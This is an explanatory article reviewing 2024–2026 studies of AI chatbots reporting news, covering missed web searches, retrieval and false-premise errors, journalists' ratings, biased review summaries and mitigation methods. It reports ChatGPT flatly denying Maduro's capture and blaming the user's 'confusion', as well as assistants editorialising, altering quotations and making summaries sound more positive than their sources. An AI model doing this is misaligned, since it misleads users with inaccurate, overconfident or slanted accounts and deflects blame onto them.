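Most chat assistants can now search the web. This should prevent post-cutoff errors, but only if the assistant runs a search, finds a page that contains the answer, gives that page precedence over what the model learned in training, and reports it faithfully. If each step succeeds for 95% of the answers that passed the previous steps, all four succeed for only about 81% of answers (0.95⁴).

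### Deciding to search

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. For *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, WIRED asked several assistants why this had happened, shortly before 9 am in New York, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Claude searched the web and corrected itself, and Gemini did not deny the capture. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded. According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, it then attributed the user's "confusion" to causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service marketed as giving real-time answers, also denied the capture.

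WIRED called such errors expected behaviour, because this version of ChatGPT had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University rejected that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time.

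Searching takes computing power and delays the reply, so assistants don't do it for every question. A router uses the prompt and its context to determine whether to search, and it can misclassify a question about today's news as one the training data can answer. Companies don't disclose how their routers work. A Perplexity spokesman told WIRED that the company's system had flagged one question as "likely fraud" and therefore used fewer resources on it.

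Claude found enough coverage on the morning itself, so the most likely explanation is that no search ran. But one repeated question can't prove that the router was at fault, because by 5 January there was much more coverage to find and OpenAI could have adjusted the system after WIRED's article. CJR calls the missing search a product defect, since the companies advertise live search and users can't see when it hasn't run.

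*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on multiple-choice questions about the day's news in the United States and Canada, with and without web search. Accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. Guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so the models could often infer a likely answer from their training data about the people and places involved.

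### Finding the right page

The full experiment ran for two weeks in February 2026 and covered six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day, a language model wrote 25 questions per service about specific details in that day's articles, for a total of 2,100. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%.

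Three model judges sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but chatbots answered from English-language shipping reports that put it at 10–12%.

It's debatable whether an answer like that is wrong. The two figures may refer to different dates or definitions, and the test counts only the BBC article's figure as correct. This scoring makes the chatbots look less accurate than they are, but the multiple-choice format has the opposite effect. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

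All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, so the problem seems to be the search. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The team ran all its queries from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

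Legal restrictions also affect which pages an assistant can use. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its articles without permission. Three of the chatbots cited it in fewer than 1% of their answers and had to find the same facts elsewhere.

A search can also return propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked AI assistants how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek repeated a false claim that more than a third had, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot took the same claim from a site in a network of 13 fake news outlets.

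### Questions with a false premise

Users often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news, and an assistant may then search for pages that fit the mistake. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one fact in each of 100 questions and adding a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
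| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

These four had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions. The fall is partly due to the scoring, which required the chatbot to choose the sixth option. In one case, the article reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of a set of policies, but the question attributed the figure to the wrong organisation. A chatbot could point out the mistake, choose 53% and still lose the mark. This may explain why Claude noticed far more false premises than it got credit for. The scoring explains less of GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

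The Maduro question had a true premise that sounded false. Training assistants to challenge premises more readily would probably help them handle altered questions, but it may also make them deny more real events when they don't search.

### Training memory against retrieved evidence

Even with the right page in its prompt, a model may stick to what it learned in training. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured how often this happens. They asked seven models to judge claims as true or false without evidence, several times each, and called a verdict confident if it was the same every time. They then supplied evidence and calculated two rates:

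correction rate = (wrong verdicts that accurate evidence put right) / (all wrong verdicts)

persistence rate = (right verdicts that survived false evidence) / (all right verdicts)

The claims came from fact-checking collections, including PolitiFact and Snopes. GPT-4o made the false evidence by rewriting the real evidence with different names or a contrary meaning. A separate set contained 3,995 true claims about events after every model's cutoff, and the team kept only claims that a model had rejected when given no evidence.

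| Model | Persistence, confident verdicts | Correction, confident verdicts | Correction, post-cutoff claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 31% | 97% |

No model corrected even half of its confident errors. With accurate evidence in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 still rejected about three-quarters of the true claims about events after their training cutoffs. Such a model might have denied Maduro's capture even after finding accurate reports of it.

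Llama-3-8B's 97% is less impressive than it looks because every post-cutoff claim in the set is true, so a model that tends to answer "True" whenever it receives evidence will score well. When given false evidence, the same model changed 70% of its confident, correct verdicts.

Commercial assistants seem to have this problem less often. In the BBC news test, the judges found that a chatbot had overridden the evidence it retrieved in 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%. The choice of questions may partly explain the difference, since Sun and colleagues deliberately tested cases where memory and evidence conflicted, whereas a model rarely has strong prior expectations about a detail in that day's news. Most of the commercial systems are also newer and larger, and size appears to help: the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 balanced correction and persistence much better than the smaller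 ones.

Sun and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The model judges each claim five times from memory and five times with the evidence, each time giving a probability p that the claim is true. The remedy then measures how much the five probabilities disagree:

JSD = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one-half. If every run gives 0.9, JSD is 0. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is 0.5 and JSD is about 0.53. The program uses the verdict based on the evidence unless the verdicts from memory are clearly steadier, with a JSD lower by roughly 0.06 to 0.08.

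This method beat eight alternatives on four of six models, but its accuracy was only 57% to 63% when half the evidence was accurate and half was false. One reason may be that a model can give the same wrong verdict every time it reads a convincing false page, which makes consistency a poor sign of truth.

### How journalists rated the answers

The largest study of how assistants report the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real audience searches.

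Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted those blocks for the test. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, choosing from no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know".

| Criterion | What the journalists checked | Answers with significant issues |
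|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and direct quotations are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer separates the two | 6% |
| Editorialising | Whether it adds opinions that readers could attribute to the broadcaster | 6% |
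| Any of these | | 45% |

With lesser issues included, 81% of answers had a fault of some kind.

Gemini contributed heavily to the 45% figure, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Almost all of the difference came from sourcing, where Gemini failed in 72% of answers. It often named the broadcaster with a phrase like "according to" but gave no link or linked to another site. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the request for the broadcaster's sources. Ordinary users rarely add such a request, so the sourcing figure may be too high for everyday use. The four assistants' rates of accuracy problems were much closer, at 18% to 22%.

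Old information was a common cause of factual errors. More than a month after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope in some answers. Copilot did so even in an answer that gave the date of his death.

Editorialising appeared in 141 of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content. Gemini's rate was highest, at 11%. In an answer about tariffs, ChatGPT described Trump's methods as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Such additions make the tone stronger, whereas most of the shifts in review summaries made it more neutral.

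Assistants also softened language, even inside quotation marks. A union leader had told the BBC that workers couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", and Perplexity quoted this as "drastic pay reductions". Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

Some answers were misleading because they omitted important context. ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, researchers had studied only 29 of the 219 events in detail and found an effect in 25. Both numbers come from the source, but a reader would conclude that climate change affected about one event in nine rather than most of those studied.

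The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. The assistants may handle some languages better than others, but the journalists may also have applied different standards. They were judging how the assistants used their employers' work, and the assistants compete with those employers for the same audience, which could have made the journalists strict.

### The two BBC rounds

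The BBC had run a similar test of the same four assistants in December 2024. In the BBC's own sample, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in that test to 37% of 237 in the 2025 round. That drop of 14 percentage points is about 3.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop of about 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance.

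Changes in the assistants may not explain all of the improvement. The broadcasters had to choose the questions for the second round further in advance, so fewer of them were probably about developing stories, which assistants handle badly. But the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to hide progress.

### Answers from supplied documents

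When a user uploads documents, the assistant doesn't have to find them on the web, so errors in how it reports them are easier to isolate. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, court papers and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about testimony in particular cases.

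Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The assistants seldom invented names or numbers. More often, they added unsupported descriptions, such as saying an article was "written for a general audience", or presented a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. Hagar and colleagues call this overconfidence. It is hard to spot because the people and events in the answer are real.

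Hallucinations appeared in 13% of the answers from NotebookLM, which attaches citations, compared with 40% for each of the other tools. Hagar and colleagues attribute this advantage to the citations and recommend such tools to newsrooms. However, the 13% is only two answers out of 15, and one researcher did all the labelling. If the tools were equally reliable, a gap this large in NotebookLM's favour would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

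### The Forum AI test and what the percentages count

The start-up Forum AI found a far higher figure in May 2026, when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so the other 54% must have failed only on bias or sources. Grok had the highest rate of factual errors, at almost 52%.

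Of the answers about foreign policy, 35% cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT. A state outlet can be the right source for a government's official position, so citing one isn't always a fault.

Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts on foreign affairs and geopolitics. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. Without those data, outsiders can't tell how strictly the answers were graded for bias, the criterion on which people are most likely to disagree.

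The main figures from these tests don't measure the same thing:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Grader | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | An answer with any significant issue | Journalists | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | A wrong choice among five options | Answer key | 12% |
| Hagar and colleagues | An answer with any hallucination | One researcher | 30% |
| Forum AI | An election answer that fails on accuracy, bias or sources | The company's own model | 90% |
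| UC San Diego study, without search | A true news item judged false | Answer key | 60% |

Length alone can produce large differences. If each claim in an answer has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with k claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a one-word verdict is wrong 2% of the time, but an answer with 20 claims contains at least one error 33% of the time. The same model could therefore score well on a true-or-false test and badly with a panel of journalists. Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. In the broadcasters' study, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

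Measuring how much retrieval helps therefore requires testing the same questions with search on and off. Subtracting the San Diego figure from any of the others would not show this.

### Results from 2026 and the trend

NewsGuard has run the longest series of repeated tests, checking how often leading chatbots repeat false claims circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to figures the EBU quotes. If all the remaining answers rejected the false claim, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Chatbots that had gained web search gave more right answers and more wrong ones because they had stopped declining to answer.

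By January 2026 the rate had fallen to just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round used only ten false claims, and the topics change with the news, so some of the fall may come from easier claims.

In the second half of 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly pushed back against the false stories. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, though they also pushed back more often than not. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, every chatbot caught the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

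Seven Chinese chatbots did worse in another NewsGuard audit that month. They failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports.

Leading Western chatbots therefore probably repeat known falsehoods less often than they did in August 2025. But a chatbot that rejected every surprising premise would do well on these tests, including the monastery question, and still deny a real event like Maduro's capture.

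There is no comparable trend after mid-2025 for the faults the broadcasters measured, such as poor sourcing and editorialising. The EBU's members wanted to continue the study on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. The tests described here also predate the models that leading developers released in the autumn of 2026.

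## Effects on readers' decisions and beliefs

One peer reviewer said the San Diego study's biggest problem was that the team had never tested whether altered content affects people's decisions. Alessa and colleagues responded with a purchase experiment.

### The purchase experiment

The team recruited 70 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants read about everyday products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, either in a customer's original review or in a model's summary of it. According to UC San Diego, the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes of tone. In each example, the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary.

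Live Science reports that participants chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for it after reading the summary.

Alessa and colleagues write in their abstract that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a summary, and the university's press release repeats the phrase. The gap is actually 31.4 percentage points, which is a 60% increase over the 52.3% who chose the product after reading the original.

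Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The team's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the two percentages differ from what chance would produce, is 78, and anything above about 4 counts as significant. If both groups gave the same number of answers, a value of 78 implies about 690 answers, or roughly ten per participant. One person's answers may resemble each other, which would make the test overstate the significance. But even if each person had effectively given only one answer, the statistic would be about 8, and chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

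The 83.7% is harder to interpret. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, such as a kettle or a water filter, and that only one of the two had a summary with a shifted tone. People with no preference would pick each product half the time, which is close to the 52.3% for the original reviews. If that report is accurate, the experiment shows that a wrongly positive summary can lead shoppers to choose one kettle over another, but not that it persuades them to buy a kettle when they didn't want one.

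Comparing a summary with the original review does not isolate the effect of tone. The summary is also shorter and tidier, and people may prefer a product because its description is easier to read. Testing faithful summaries of the same reviews would show how much of the difference in preference comes from readability.

### How often a shopper would meet such a summary

Cases like those in the experiment are uncommon. In the preprint by Alessa and colleagues, the four original models turned a neutral or negative review positive in 3.7% to 4.0% of their review summaries. Some of these may be labelling errors by the model judge. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

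Suppose every wrongly positive summary raised the share of people choosing the product by 31.4 percentage points and all other summaries had no effect. The average rise across all summaries would be about 1.2 points (0.0385 × 31.4). A shopper who read ten summaries would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one that was wrongly positive.

The other summaries probably do affect shoppers, and many would make them less likely to buy. When every change of sentiment label is counted, GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of reviews sound more positive and 8.1% more negative, while Phi-3-mini made 10.7% more positive and 23.8% more negative. The experiment therefore shows that a shift in tone can change choices, but not that the average summary raises sales.

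Shopping and travel sites often summarise many reviews of one product together. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews, using VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with about 2.5 to 3 stars, and was also wider for hotels with few reviews.

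Part of that gap probably arises because VADER adds up scores for individual words and compresses the total, so a text with many mildly pleasant words scores close to 1. A hotel with four glowing reviews and one furious review would have a middling average, but an accurate summary of all five would be mostly praise and could score close to 1. The gap is also limited for the best hotels, because their reviews already score near the top of the scale.

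A field experiment on the travel site Trip.com provides some evidence that ordinary summaries raise sales. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) found that an AI summary of a hotel's reviews increased purchase rates. Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. Summaries could therefore raise sales without distorting the reviews, since people who compare more hotels are more likely to find one that suits them.

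### When a change of tone counts as harm

The reviewer who asked for evidence from people also defended some changes of tone and emphasis as editorial judgment, and objected that the study set no threshold for harmful changes. "Would a 10% rate be acceptable?" the reviewer asked. Alessa and colleagues replied that the purchase experiment showed a real effect on decisions, but accepted that they didn't know how the effect grows with the amount of alteration. The area chair called the experiment a pilot study and shared the reviewer's concern that some alterations matter much more than others, depending on the application.

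The acceptable error rate may depend on how the summaries are used. If 4% of summaries are wrongly positive, the harm to shoppers is small when the product is a kettle they can return. The same rate would be far more serious in summaries of healthcare documents or of students' profiles in school admissions, two uses that Alessa mentioned to Live Science. Alessa also suggested that the effect on decisions could be much more extreme when the stakes are high. The experiment provides no evidence on this, and people might instead read more carefully when a decision matters more.

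Under a 1983 US Federal Trade Commission standard, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. Quan and Shen argue that overly positive AI summaries may meet this standard, which doesn't depend on a rate. The purchase experiment supports their argument for extreme cases because it shows that the change in tone affected people's choices.

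This test is more useful than the framing-change rate for deciding what counts as harm, because it depends on what a reader would do differently. Softening "terrible" to "poor" would rarely meet it, but omitting that a customer returned the product might.

### Summaries and opinions

Larger experiments have tested whether summaries change opinions on public issues. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed twelve results on its topic, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

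Attitudes moved towards the summary's side by almost 0.4 points on a six-point scale, even though the summary contained only information already in the results. Summaries of harms also changed people's stated intentions, while summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on intentions. A summary of harms affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, as one would expect if readers also have a primacy bias.

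These summaries were one-sided by design. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested ones with no requested slant. Their 1,912 participants read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, in either Wikipedia summaries or factually accurate GPT-4o summaries. Some of the GPT-4o summaries had a deliberate liberal or conservative slant, and the others came from a prompt that only told the model to act as a historian and teacher. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

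The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small. At a d of 0.25, about 60% of people who saw the summary would have a more favourable attitude than the average person who did not.

| Experiment | Text | Compared with | Effect on opinion (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Summary of benefits | Same results, no summary | 0.25 more favourable |
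| Xu and colleagues | Summary of harms | Same results, no summary | 0.27 less favourable |
| Shu and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-4o summary | Wikipedia | 0.14 more liberal |
| Shu and colleagues | Liberal GPT-4o summary | Wikipedia | 0.28 more liberal |
| Shu and colleagues | Conservative GPT-4o summary | Wikipedia | 0.13 more conservative |

The ordinary summaries moved the average opinion from 3.47 to 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Shu and colleagues attribute this to a latent bias in GPT-4o. But the comparison with Wikipedia shows only that the two sources differ, and Wikipedia isn't necessarily neutral. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the senior author, Daniel Karell, calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment can't show whether the effects add up or fade, because participants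 read only two summaries and answered straight after each one.

Changing individual words may affect readers less than changing what a text includes. In one of two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced the emotive words in partisan articles with milder synonyms and changed nothing else. Conservative readers found the edited articles no less biased and no more trustworthy than the originals. The large effect in the purchase experiment may have arisen because its summaries could omit complaints as well as soften them. However, judging whether an article is biased is a different task from choosing a product, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

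### Wrong and uncertain fact-checks

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on fact-checks with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5) or by people. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

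ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and being unsure about 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Human fact-checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed hardly any of those, so the difference doesn't mean that people distrust a machine's verdict.

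When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, readers' belief in that headline fell by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points and willingness to share rose by 9.77. Unsure verdicts can mislead too, perhaps because readers take "unsure" to mean "possibly true". But these results come from only four wrongly rejected headlines and two uncertain ones, so the figures could depend on the stories chosen. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna also warns that the version of ChatGPT tested is "now outdated" and that participants saw only a single response.

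Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025. Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. Seeing the chatbots' checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Newer systems with access to current posts and web pages may do more good than ChatGPT did in the earlier experiment, but they still make mistakes that readers may believe.

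Fact-checks can also affect what people do with a post. LSE USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes an experiment in which fictional posts on a simulated social media feed endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. The researcher randomly varied whether a post had a fact-check and what kind it was. As the title indicates, AI fact-checks looked the most promising for reducing engagement, but people can stop engaging with a post and still believe it.

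Relying on these tools may weaken readers' own judgment over time. Conner-Simons, in an article about an MIT Media Lab study, reports that people who used AI to verify news became worse at spotting misinformation once they no longer had the AI.

### Labels, warnings and visible sources

Telling readers that a text comes from AI doesn't seem to be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. Participants in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues knew that ChatGPT had written the fact-checks, and its wrong verdicts still reduced their belief in true headlines.

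Naming the model can also introduce a new bias. Renault and colleagues found that responses to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew Grok had written them, but responses to Perplexity's did not.

A warning that made people trust AI less might work better. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits had more influence on the attitudes of people with greater general trust in AI, but trust made no difference to the influence of summaries of harms. The researchers also measured trust but didn't try to change it, so people with high and low trust may have differed in other ways.

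Visible sources also have a mixed record. In the same experiment, readers' attitudes shifted even though results supporting the other side appeared beside the summary. The links were fictitious and did not work, so readers who would normally have opened a source could not. The team has since run a version with working links. On a real site, a link helps only readers who follow it, and the summaries on Trip.com led users to read fewer of the detailed reviews.

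Showing evidence may also change how much people trust a fact-checker without helping them judge whether it is right. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults verdicts from a human or an AI fact-checker. Some verdicts came with evidence, some pointed to features typical of fake news and some had no explanation. Trust depended on how strongly the display made people think of machines as accurate and impartial, and a wrong verdict can also give that impression.

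None of these experiments tested a warning that a summary sounds more positive than the review behind it, which is the most specific warning a shop could give. A shop could find such summaries by comparing each summary's tone with its review's, as the San Diego team did, and show the original review instead.

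## Eighteen mitigation methods and their measured effects

Labels and links leave an altered summary as it is. Alessa and colleagues also looked for ways to stop models from altering content in the first place. They tested 18 methods, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checks:

| Where it acts | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Self-awareness prompt | Tells the model to keep the tone and cover every part |
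| Prompt | Chain of thought | Has the model describe the beginning, middle and end before summarising |
| Prompt | Cloze-style prompt | Has the model fill in a blank for each part first |
| Prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Has the model list how bias could distort its draft, then rewrite it |
| Prompt | Self-help | Has the model criticise the coverage of its draft, then rewrite it |
| Division of the text | Partial summaries | Summarises each third, then merges the results in a second pass |
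| Division of the text | Weighted summaries | Summarises each third within a fixed share of the total length |
| Order of the text | Attention sorting | Reorders paragraphs by how much attention the model gives them |
| Order of the text | Shuffling | Puts the sentences in random order |
| Choice of words | Forced balanced coverage | Favours words from parts the summary has neglected |
| Choice of words | Weighted token decoding | Makes negative words less likely and keywords from the middle more likely |
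| Choice of words | Mirostat | Keeps the words at a steady level of unpredictability |
| Choice of words | Rejection sampling | Rejects a word that would make coverage less even |
| Choice of words | Self-debias decoding | Makes words less likely if a prompt that invites bias would favour them |
| Choice of words | Local-explanation guard | Has the model explain its word choices and rejects those that reveal a bias |
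| Fact-checking instruction | Prompt calibration | Sets strict conditions for answering "True" |
| Fact-checking instruction | Knowledge-boundary prompt | Tells the model its training cutoff |
| Fact-checking instruction | Epistemic tagging | Has the model mark each verdict as high or low confidence |

The abstracts of both versions of the study mention three model families, but the preprint's results for these methods cover only two, Llama and Phi.

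### How the main summary methods work

The self-awareness prompt is a short instruction placed before the source text. It tells the model to act as an unbiased summariser, preserve the original sentiment and not omit the middle of the text.

To make a weighted summary, a program splits the text into thirds, has the model summarise each one separately, and joins the results. The three summaries get 33%, 34% and 33% of the total length, so the opening can't take up most of the summary, however important it is.

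Weighted token decoding changes word probabilities while the model is writing. Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds the logarithm of a weight to the logits of selected words. The team used a weight of 0.3 for negative words and 2.0 for keywords from the middle of the source. For example, if "disappointing" has a probability of 40%, the weight reduces its share to 0.12 while the other candidates keep their combined 0.60, so its new probability is 0.12/0.72, or about 17%.

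Mirostat adjusts the temperature, a number by which the program divides all the logits. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely. After each token, the program updates the temperature T in three steps:

s = −log p

μ(new) = μ − η · (s − μ*)

T = exp(μ(new))

Here p is the probability of the token just chosen, s is its surprise, μ* is the target surprise and η sets the speed of adjustment. The team set μ* to 2.0 and η to 0.1. If the model chooses a token with a probability of 50%, its surprise is 0.69, which is 1.31 below the target. μ then rises by 0.131 and the temperature rises by about 14%, so the next choice is a little more random.

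The original algorithm, from *Mirostat* (2020), uses similar feedback to adjust a limit on surprise rather than the temperature, and excludes every word above that limit. It was meant to control how predictable and repetitive a text is. Neither version tracks which part of the source a word comes from, so any effect on coverage would be indirect.

The preprint also reports one fixed setting for all runs, under which the program always picks the most probable token. Changing the temperature does not change which token is most probable. The Mirostat runs must therefore have used another setting, which makes them harder to compare with the basic run.

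### Effects on tone

The table gives the results for reviews. "Tone" is the framing-change rate, and "primacy" is the primacy score. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: tone, primacy | Llama-3-8B: tone, primacy | Phi-3-mini: tone, primacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic run | 14.9%, 7.4% | 14.5%, 7.0% | 34.5%, 5.4% |
| Self-awareness prompt | 24.0%, 19.7% | 15.2%, 22.9% | 25.5%, 14.5% |
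| Chain of thought | 23.6%, 19.9% | 15.3%, 22.6% | 23.9%, 14.1% |
| Cloze-style prompt | 23.8%, 19.8% | 15.2%, 21.9% | 24.7%, 13.6% |
| Counterfactual simulation | 23.7%, 20.2% | 14.7%, 22.5% | 22.8%, 14.4% |
| Self-help | 23.0%, 20.6% | 15.2%, 21.8% | 22.8%, 14.3% |
| Partial summaries | 21.0%, 14.8% | 16.5%, 15.4% | 28.0%, 11.5% |
| Weighted summaries | 20.7%, 15.4% | 15.1%, 15.1% | 22.6%, 11.2% |
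| Attention sorting | 19.8%, 16.8% | 16.9%, 17.5% | 33.1%, 9.9% |
| Shuffling | 26.6%, 10.8% | 21.2%, 11.5% | 28.2%, 9.3% |
| Forced balanced coverage | 21.0%, 17.5% | 15.6%, 19.5% | 31.5%, 7.6% |
| Weighted token decoding | 18.9%, 17.3% | 13.6%, 18.4% | 25.0%, 9.8% |
| Mirostat | 20.0%, 12.2% | 13.8%, 15.5% | 33.2%, 4.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 19.8%, 16.7% | 14.3%, 18.9% | 22.7%, 8.2% |
| Self-debias decoding | 22.9%, 14.3% | 16.0%, 18.8% | 28.8%, 7.1% |
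| Local-explanation guard | 20.2%, 17.9% | 16.1%, 18.9% | 22.5%, 9.4% |

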